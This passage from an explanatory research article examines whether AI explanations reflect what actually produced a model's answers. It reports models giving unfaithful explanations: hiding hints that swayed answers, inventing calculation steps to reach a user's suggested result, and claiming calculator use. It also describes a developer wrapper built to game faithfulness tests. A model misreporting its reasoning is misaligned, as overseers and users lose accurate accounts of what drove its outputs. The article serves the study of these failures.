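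They may be too strict about the third claim. In a literal sense, the highlighted text is always enough for a select-predict model, because the predictor receives nothing else. But the design doesn't guarantee that the text's meaning was enough by itself, since the selection could also carry a code or reflect a prior decision. The same ambiguity affects their solution.

### Answer first, highlight afterwards

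Jacovi and Goldberg call their solution predict-select-verify. It gives up on summaries and aims to satisfy the evidence reading:

1. The predictor reads the full text and gives an answer, ŷ = m_p(x).
2. The selector picks a highlight h to support that answer.
3. The predictor reads only the highlighted words. The highlight is acceptable only if the answer is the same, so that m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

Because the answer comes first, the selector can no longer determine it by passing a coded message. The highlight can't make the model less accurate either. But the predictor has to handle both full and masked texts, so Jacovi and Goldberg used BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanked-out words. They also included randomly highlighted texts when they trained it for the task.

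In the film review example, the predictor reads the whole review and answers "negative" because of "Iran". The selector highlights "disappointed". On its own, that word points weakly towards a negative review, so the predictor again answers "negative" and the highlight passes the check. The reader sees the same misleading word as before. Every claim in the evidence column is true, and the check has worked as intended, but "Iran" remains hidden. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the highlight need not include everything that influenced the answer. That is good enough only if readers understand it, and someone who sees a single highlighted word could easily take it for the main reason.

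### Why this class and not that one?

Many highlights would usually pass the check, and some of them are trivial. To choose a more informative one, Jacovi and Goldberg use contrastive explanation, which asks why the model gave its answer, c, rather than a foil, ĉ.

In the manual version, the user first names a foil and then highlights the words h that they think support it. The predictor reads those words alone. If it does not answer ĉ, the user has learned that the model does not treat this passage as support for the foil. If it does answer ĉ, the software looks for the smallest addition, h_Δ, that brings back the original answer:

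h_c = argmin |h + h_Δ|, subject to |h_Δ| > 0 and m_p((h + h_Δ) ⊙ x) = c

In words, h_c is the shortest highlight that contains the user's words, adds at least one more, and makes the predictor answer c again. (The numbered steps in the paper state the condition for this search the other way round, but the definition only makes sense in this order.)

One of their examples is a news story from AG News headlined "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit". The correct class was Business, but the model classified it as Sci/Tech. Jacovi and Goldberg used an automatic version of the procedure, in which the software chooses h by searching for the longest highlight that makes the predictor answer with the foil. They found that the model would have chosen Business if it had been given the body of the story without the headline. Adding back any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from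 the headline was enough to return the answer to Sci/Tech.

This tells a developer that the headline changed the answer, but it tells them less about the three words. The body of the story also begins with "Siemens", so the company's name was already in the highlight before the software added it again. And if h really is the longest highlight that gives Business, any highlight one word longer must give a different answer, whatever the added word is. The manual version avoids this problem because the user chooses h.

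Each of the three uses gets something from the procedure:

- **Dispute.** A user who thinks a passage supports Business can check whether the model answers Business from that passage alone. If not, they have grounds to complain that the model misjudged it. If so, they can't say that the model is blind to the passage, and have to argue about the added words.
- **Debugging.** The added words show a developer what is enough to push the model away from the correct class.
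- **Advice.** Someone who doesn't know the right answer can see what outweighs the case for the alternative, and trust the model less if the added words seem irrelevant.

The procedure could also reveal the effect of "Iran". A user might choose "positive" as the foil and highlight "Interesting movie". If the model predicts "positive" from those words, the software searches for the smallest addition that changes the prediction to "negative". Either "disappointed" or "Iran" might be enough alone. The formula doesn't rank additions of equal length, so the user would be sure to see "Iran" only if the software displayed all ties, as Jacovi and Goldberg did for the Siemens story.

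### How much the check proves

The verification step proves that the highlighted words are sufficient, meaning that the predictor gives the same class when it reads them alone. This doesn't show that those words were especially important, because long reviews often repeat themselves and many different parts may be sufficient. Hsia and colleagues found that a model's confidence in its own answers on film reviews averaged 85.8% when it read only the highlighted words, and was still 77.7% when it read everything except those words.

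The test also depends on how the model treats text full of gaps. Zheng and colleagues object that masked sentences are unlike ordinary training data, so the predictor's answers to them may be arbitrary. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, extend this point using Jacovi and Goldberg's own idea of social misalignment. They imagine a model that classifies the sentiment of single words. To measure how important a word is, a researcher replaces it with a blank and compares the two outputs. But the model never saw a blank in training, so its output for one depends largely on things like its random starting values. Readers expect a measure of importance to reflect what the model learned from data, but this one partly reflects those chance factors.

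Hase and colleagues propose adding a heavily masked copy of every training text, with the same label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets and made the models much more robust to masked text. Jacovi and Goldberg had also trained their predictor on randomly highlighted texts, which addresses much of Zheng and colleagues' objection, but not all of it, because Hase and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the accidental influences are gone. This training also doesn't address how words change each other's meaning. A model may treat "disappointed" as negative alone and as positive after "not", so its answer to a fragment may not show what the fragment contributed to the full text.

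A developer could cheat on the test. Hsia and colleagues wrapped a model in a program that recognises whether an input is a complete text, a highlight or the text left after the highlight is removed. For complete texts, the program passes on the model's normal output. For highlights, it reports full confidence in the matching answer. The predictions and highlights for ordinary texts stayed the same, but the faithfulness scores rose sharply, and even random highlights scored better than the established methods did without the wrapper. Almost any highlight would pass verification with a wrapper like this. An applicant who relies on a lender's own software to dispute a decision therefore has to trust both the highlight and the software used to check it.

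Explanations used as advice can also mislead even when everyone is honest, because a highlight chosen to support an answer leaves out whatever counts against it. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, give the hypothetical example of a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". The full note implies a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital. Without "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%. They prove that methods which select words to support the predicted class can make that class look likelier than it is. A busy doctor who reads only the highlights may then miss facts that should have made them hesitate. Jethani and colleagues recommend choosing highlights that keep the probabilities of all the classes close to their values on the full text. Such highlights would be closer to a summary of the text, which predict-select-verify highlights are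 not meant to be.

The predictor's process also stays unexplained. Zheng and colleagues argue that people need to know how an explanation arises from the input, which is why they want selection to come before prediction. The researchers tested two select-predict models by replacing single words with others of similar meaning. In cases where the answer stayed the same, the highlight changed about 23% of the time for one model and 34% for the other, often at some distance from the replaced word. They then asked graduate students who knew machine learning to match highlights to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would give.

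The contrastive procedure uses a search with a stated rule to find the added words, so the user knows exactly why the software displayed "Siemens". But the user still doesn't know why adding a second "Siemens" changed the model's label for the story from business to technology.

Making the test more realistic can also require more computation. According to *Hard to Explain* (2024), an explanation that ignores unrealistic inputs needs some way to recognise them, which can be harder than the original task. Even a simple decision tree might need a deep generative network beside it to tell which inputs are realistic, so the aligned explanation could be much more complex to compute than the misaligned one.

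### Did anyone ask the readers?

Aligned faithfulness depends on what readers expect, but Jacovi and Goldberg did not test their list of expectations on readers. They describe the six claims on it as ones people could reasonably attribute to a highlight, and support their general approach with research on how people explain human behaviour. Hase and colleagues also suggest, but do not show, what people expect from a measure of importance. The completeness test that Jacovi and colleagues later proposed did not involve readers either.

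In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 sentences from reviews, with each word coloured by its supposed importance to a model. The colours were random. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings should have depended only on colour, but other things affected them too. For example, people rated short words as less important and words with strong sentiment as more important. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length.

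*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports a related effect: the phrase around a word changed how important lay readers thought the word was. The paper claims to show this effect only in one setting, English text with colour-coded words. Both studies show that readers can misread even a simple explanation. A highlight could therefore pass every test of its accuracy about the model and still mislead its reader.

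Neither study examined whether people see a highlight as a summary or as evidence, or whether they think it came before or after the answer. People may also read highlights in other ways, since Schuff and colleagues mention research showing that people also mark text because it is easy to forget or because it surprised them. Researchers could easily show people some highlights and ask which of the six claims they infer. Without such an experiment, the case for predict-select-verify rests on its designers' assumption about what readers expect.

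## How far do language models' explanations depart from what produced their answers?

A select-predict model at least limits which words can reach the predictor, but a chatbot that explains itself in prose has no such limit. Finding out how far its explanation departs from the causes of its answer therefore requires investigating those causes separately. Researchers have done this in detail for a very small problem, the sum 36 + 59.

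### Two routes to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of graph as in the Dallas example to describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers such as 36 and 59. The graph shows two parallel routes. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92, which gives the rough size of the answer. The other finds only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the routes point to 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

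To check the graph, researchers at Anthropic suppressed features in the model. Suppressing a last-digit feature disrupted the last-digit route but left the rough estimate mostly intact, and suppressing the size features did the reverse. In longhand addition, the tens digit depends on the carry from the units, so this independence is evidence that the model used another method. When the researchers suppressed the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the units column. But when they suppressed the 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

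Lindsey and colleagues found the same last-digit feature active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation. Volume 36 of *Polymer* appeared in 1995, a year the model can get by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

They also asked the model to answer 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. A teacher would accept this explanation, but it is unfaithful, because the graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same features as before.

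Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without any such guide. If that is right, a model's explanation can differ from its computation even when the model has no motive to hide anything.

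### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A wrong account of a correct sum may do little harm, but the same researchers found a case in which the written steps made a guess look like a calculation. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model had no calculator and could not work out the cosine directly, but the user said they had solved the problem by hand and got 4.

The model wrote out its steps as though it had calculated the cosine, which it gave as 0.8. According to the graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the user's suggested answer, 4, by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the model changed its steps to reach the new answer. In an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root correctly whatever answer the user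 suggested.

In another version of the cosine problem, without a suggested answer, the model said it had used a calculator. The graph showed no calculation, though the method could have missed one. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they began these examples with a clear guess about what they would find. The graphs also don't show why the model used the user's answer. These cases show that such mismatches happen, but not how often.

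### Planting a hint

Understanding a single graph could take a few hours, so most estimates of how often explanations are unfaithful come from a quicker test that needs no access to the network's internals. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours (B). If the model switches to (B), the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful reasoning trace should mention the hint.

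*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who gave models biased prompts with worked examples. For instance, they arranged the correct answers in a pattern or attributed an answer to an authority. These features influenced the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their written reasoning.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied the idea to models trained to write long reasoning traces. Young reports that they added six types of hint to exam questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left the hint out were longer, on average, than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is complete. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints came to rely on hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

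Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. When a hint changed an answer, the share of traces that mentioned its influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. The rate was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints that invited the model to agree with someone (53.9%). Young had expected it to be lowest for hints in metadata or about the grader.

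A keyword search also found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. A final answer normally leaves out much of the trace, so the figures alone can't establish suppression. But they suggest that a user who sees only the final answer usually gets the less faithful account.

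Mentions are hard to count reliably. Young reports that three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, and that on one type of hint the agreement between methods was barely better than chance. Small differences between studies therefore mean little, but the counting method is less likely to explain the large differences between models.

### Preferences in old emails

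A model that works as an agent may pick up hints from outside the user's question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, the model advised on a county-board vote about resettling Afghan refugees. Information about the user's politics came either in the user's message or through a software tool. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's preference.

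Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a mention of the hint. The trace had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. They then calculated how often an answer followed the preference without such a record:

unrecorded following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those with a record)

For example, if half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those have a record of it in the trace, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference without a record.

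All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, even though the wording was identical. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed its gap by at most 7 points. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference.

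Some answers might have matched the user's side anyway, since each question had only two sides. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the same model gave no firm answer without the information. Comparing the message with the tool is still more informative than looking at the absolute rates, which also depended on the AI judge that read the traces.

### What a hint test can miss

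Explanations that always cite the hint would get a perfect score on a standard hint test, because the test includes only answers that the hint changed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, also included answers that agreed with the hint but would have been the same without it. They gave models stories in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, with the user's opinion as the hint. They showed the transcripts to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and asked why the first model had reached its verdict. Opus cited the user's opinion for all 300 verdicts, although the opinion had changed only 150 of them.

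The models' own explanations erred in the other direction, often leaving out influences that had changed their answers. When the researchers asked Qwen3.5-397B, a newer open-weight model, why it had given its verdict, its explanations never mentioned the user's opinion, even when that opinion had changed the verdict. On exam questions, it mentioned the hint for 38% of the answers that a hint had changed. The much smaller Qwen3-8B mentioned the opinion for 1% of the changed verdicts and the hint for 9% of the changed exam answers.

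Hint tests may also become less useful as models improve. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that stronger models are misled by hints less often, which leaves fewer changed answers to examine. Karvonen and colleagues had this problem with Qwen3.5-397B, which so rarely gave a consistently wrong exam answer that they had to let some hints point to the right one. Questions of opinion may remain more useful, because greater knowledge does not settle which side to take.

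### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues propose testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, a property researchers call simulatability. An explanation that describes how the model decides should pass this test, which does not require fooling the model.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. One dataset describes patients and asks whether each has heart disease. Others concern income, employees who might leave, and moral dilemmas about driving. The second question in each pair was a counterfactual that changed at most two features of the first, such as the patient's age.

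An observer, itself an AI model, saw the first question and the model's answer, and predicted the answer to the second. It then predicted again with the model's explanation in front of it. Mayne and colleagues averaged the results of five observers and calculated the normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose observers predict correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it. The gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.30, so the explanation removed 30% of the errors. An improvement from 90% to 93% gives the same gain. A negative score means the explanation made predictions worse.

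Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. A perfect score was impossible because models sometimes answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues estimated that Qwen3-32B could reach at most 77.8%. It reached 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

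The test works only if the second question stays close to the first. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer would also need to know what the model believes about dollar bills, so a wrong prediction would not be evidence for or against the explanation.

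Larger models explained themselves better in the Qwen 3 family, where the gain rose steadily with size, but there was no clear trend among commercial models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a stronger effect of size with a different test, in which a model edits a text to change its own answer. With each doubling in size, the edits succeeded 12 percentage points more often. The larger models' edits also overlapped more with the words that people had marked as reasons. In that setting, at least, larger models' explanations were both more faithful and closer to what people expect.

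### Would another model's explanation do as well?

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the gains.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
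| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Some differences do not match the columns exactly because of rounding.)

Models' own explanations did better than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Access to their own reasoning traces might explain part of the advantage, but not for the Gemma models, which don't write reasoning traces.

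The advantage is small, however. Explanations borrowed from models that took no part in producing the answers delivered between 88% and 95% of the gain. Most of the predictive value therefore comes from information that a well-informed outsider could also have provided. Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged knowledge in a different test, where a model trained to predict its own behaviour did no better than another model trained on the same data.

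### Four men or four women

Explanations that help on average can still mislead in particular cases. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in 15.1% of cases for Qwen 3 0.6B, their smallest model, and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B. Among the commercial models they list, the rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 8.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

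In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, so that staying on course would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

The stated principle would have kept the car on course both times. A reader who believed it would have predicted the second answer wrongly and had no reason to suspect that the victims' sex affected the answer. With only one answer to each version, the difference could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

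Mayne and colleagues think the main problem is that models struggle to describe how they use the features most relevant to the task. In the income questions, changing a person's education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, while changing their sex, race or age made little difference. The wider results do not suggest that models mainly use explanations to cover up bias.

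### A false story can predict well

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour without describing what caused it, as the addition example shows. Someone who believes that Claude carries the 1 will predict that it answers 85 to 47 + 38, and will be right if the model adds correctly, because longhand addition and the model's two routes give the same answer. Testing the model on more sums would only strengthen this false belief. Its predictions would fail if the model made a mistake that longhand addition would not produce, or if someone suppressed one of the routes.

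Mayne and colleagues' formula would neither reward nor penalise the story about carrying, since an observer would predict 85 with or without it. A high gain is good evidence that an explanation contains something true about the pattern of a model's answers, but many different computations can produce the same pattern.

Another problem is that AI observers may barely use the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of text classifiers, using test sets in which the classifier was wrong half the time. An observer predicting the classifier's answers would score 50% by always giving the correct label. But on several datasets, observers that saw only the class names scored above 70%, so they reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any explanation.

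The content of the explanations often made little difference to their scores. One explanation listed words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth" as evidence for "dentist", while another listed academic words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Average scores for the set of professions that included dentists were identical, at 71.2%. When the researchers replaced the class names with neutral labels to stop observers from guessing, the best-scoring explanations simply revealed the hidden names.

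Mayne and colleagues avoid part of this problem by subtracting what observers can predict without the explanation. A small gain might still mean either that the explanation contains little information about the model or that the observer did not use that information.

### Odd behaviour in ordinary conversations

Mayne and colleagues drew their questions from neat tables of features, whereas Karvonen and colleagues looked for strange behaviour in real conversations. An AI investigator flagged something odd in a model's responses, edited the prompt in various ways, and measured how often the behaviour recurred. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. The code used the names "max" and "min" misleadingly, and after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses.

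Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own odd behaviour, and gave the explanations to five observers of varying ability. Each observer had to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The explanations did not help any of them. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Mayne and colleagues' because mistakes in open-ended conversations are harder to explain than classifications of tabular data. The observers also saw the whole conversation, and the strongest of them already predicted well from that.

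A mistaken explanation can look reasonable. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning turned on, had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and the reason in its trace was that the show "was a big hit". When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Moving the show did not change how famous it was, so fame cannot have been the main reason.

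Tools that read a network's internal state did no better than self-explanations on this kind of test. Karvonen and colleagues tried three such tools, including the natural language autoencoder that Šekrst and Geld criticised. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but they identified the feature as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

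The autoencoder's descriptions could also be plausible and wrong. In one task, Gemma chose a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default settings of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, of whom xqc is one. An observer who had read the descriptions predicted, wrongly, that changing the default would make no difference.

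### Three assumptions about changing the input

All of these behavioural tests are perturbation tests, because they change an input and observe the output. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that such tests do not suit language models' self-explanations. They do not discuss simulatability separately, but much of their argument also applies to it. Their argument centres on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020.

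Under the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that even one model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input. The addition study is a clearer counterexample, because a pupil who carries the 1 and a network that combines a rough estimate with the last digit both answer 95.

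According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. But a missing comma can change a language model's answer. If a researcher deletes a word cited in the explanation and the answer changes, the cause may be the loss of the word's meaning or just the fact that the text was altered. Repeated trials help separate these possibilities. Karvonen and colleagues took 30 responses to each version of a prompt and counted an edit as effective only if it changed the frequency of the behaviour they were studying by at least 50 percentage points. They also filtered out unstable behaviour, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a slight rewording.

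Tests that delete or mask words depend on the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may still predict a review's sentiment after a researcher removes every word that expresses sentiment, because it can use what it learned in training. They say that an unchanged answer can count as evidence that the explanation was unfaithful. But an explanation can be faithful even if the answer doesn't change. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "unwatchable", either word may be enough for a negative verdict, so deleting one would change nothing even if both had contributed.

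Altered text can also be so unnatural that the model refuses to answer, and text written by another AI may contain patterns that the model uses. Mayne and colleagues avoid these problems in most of their tests by using real records as counterfactuals. Because two features can change at once, their method also captures some interactions that deleting single words would miss. Tests with planted hints don't require deleting text, but they check only whether the model mentions one known cause, so a trace could mention the hint and still misdescribe everything else that influenced the answer.

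Every behavioural test is open to at least one of these objections. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) recommends using several measures of faithfulness together. Developers have not agreed on a common set. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it said it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both reporting such evaluations, but in different ways, and that no leading developer was publishing a comprehensive set.

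## What do people gain and lose when given the explanation they expect?

Some researchers think people benefit from human-like explanations of a model's behaviour even when those explanations don't describe what the model computed, so they have deliberately built systems that produce them.

### A frog with reasons

*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) proposed explaining a machine's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". The computer scientist Mark Riedl, who thinks an explanation should tell a fitting story, helped to develop this idea. Ehsan and colleagues point out that people often lack conscious access to their reasons and make up plausible ones when asked, yet listeners still accept these reasons as some insight into the speaker's mind. Human-like explanations should also be quick to produce and easy for non-experts to follow. Ehsan and colleagues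 say that the explanations need not reflect the machine's true decision process, and that people who need more accuracy may also need other kinds of explanation.

They tested the idea on *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river with floating logs. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues asked 60 people to play the game for a later version, described in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019). The game paused for ten seconds after each move so that players could say why they had made it. The researchers collected spoken reasons for more than 2,000 moves. They then trained a neural network of the kind used for translation to produce a reason from the board and the frog's position, latest move and remaining lives. One of its outputs was "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log."

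The input includes the move but nothing about how the player chose it. If two programs made the same move in the same position, the network would explain both moves the same way, even if one program had planned ahead and the other had looked up a number in a table.

People liked these explanations. In the 2017 study, 53 people watched videos of three robots that behaved identically while crossing a field of obstacles to fetch food. One gave human-like reasons, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers for the value of its options. The robot that gave reasons received the most first-place rankings for satisfaction, and the one that displayed numbers received the most last-place rankings. Participants liked the reasons because they explained the moves, had personality, were fun and gave enough detail. One person said the robot "felt like a friend", and another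 said its explanations let them get into its mind, although the explanations could at most have shown them how human players think about *Frogger*.

In the 2019 paper, 128 people rated the network's explanations above randomly selected human ones, but below the best human ones. Another 65 people compared explanations from two versions of the network, one given only a 7-by-7 window around the frog and the other given the whole board. The whole-board explanations sounded more like long-term planning, and 48 people said these gave them more confidence in the frog, while 15 chose the other version's. Similar majorities would prefer them from a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18). Some participants wanted to use the explanations to find and fix faults in a robot's reasoning.

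They might have been fixing the wrong thing. Ehsan and colleagues had found that a learning program could play the game well when it saw only the small window. A whole-board explanation could wrongly suggest that such a program anticipated traffic it had no information about. The study could not test for this error because human players made the moves in the videos.

Ehsan and Riedl (2021) warn in *Explainability Pitfalls* that explanations can do harm even when nobody intends to manipulate the user. Their case study concerned unwarranted trust in numerical explanations, so the danger extends beyond friendly prose.

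### Eight exam problems

The *Frogger* studies measured what people thought of explanations, but not whether the explanations improved their decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but would usually struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each person saw an AI's answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. They were paid $3 plus $0.25 for each correct judgement.

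The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **Answer only.** Participants saw no explanation.
- **Reasoning trace.** They saw the full text that R1 wrote before answering.
- **Summary.** They saw a short summary of the trace by another model, similar to what commercial chatbots display.
- **One-sided explanation.** DeepSeek V3, a different model, received the problem and R1's answer, with an instruction to explain why the answer was correct. The instruction was the same when the answer was wrong.
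- **Two-sided explanation.** V3 gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
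| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

(The last column differs by up to about one percentage point from what the first two columns imply.)

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Right and wrong answers were equally common, so we can calculate this share from the percentages in the table. It is 58.0 / (74.0 + 58.0) = 43.9% for one-sided explanations and 54.2 / 114.6 = 47.3% for the answer alone.

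One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8. People therefore accepted more wrong answers, but a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong. Someone who acts on every answer they accept would still act on more wrong answers in total.

In Palod and colleagues' table, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer, although they say that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased it compared with no explanation. They acknowledge the answer-only figure in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. Compared with the answer alone, two-sided explanations, summaries and traces all led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, though traces increased rejection of wrong answers by only 0.2 points. Palod and colleagues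 say that only two-sided explanations did both.

The samples are also small. Twenty-five people who each judge four wrong answers make 100 judgements, so the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% is about four judgements. Even if the judgements were independent, the standard error of this difference (roughly, how much it would typically vary by chance) would be about 7 points. The rise in acceptance of right answers is about twice its standard error, so it is more likely to be real. The main text reports no significance tests.

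### Better judgement or more agreement?

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people yes/no questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional AI. Adding an explanation raised agreement with the AI from 67.2% to 78.2% when it was right and from 78.2% to 82.8% when it was wrong. Right and wrong answers were again equally common, so the same formula gives a fall in false trust from 53.8% to 51.4%. In both studies, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, but the increase was larger when the AI was right.

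Participants did not seem to notice when an explanation supported a wrong answer. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justification 5.52 on average for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made them less curious. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question, but only 27.6% did when it came with one. This resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's worry that the judge, given a convincing explanation, has less reason to look further.

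Links to sources, without an explanation, reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, although participants opened a link only about 28% of the time. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

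Earlier studies often reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually more accurate than the people it was helping. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often is likely to improve their score, even if it doesn't improve their understanding.

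Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks in which the AI was about as accurate as they were. In two, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and in the third they answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

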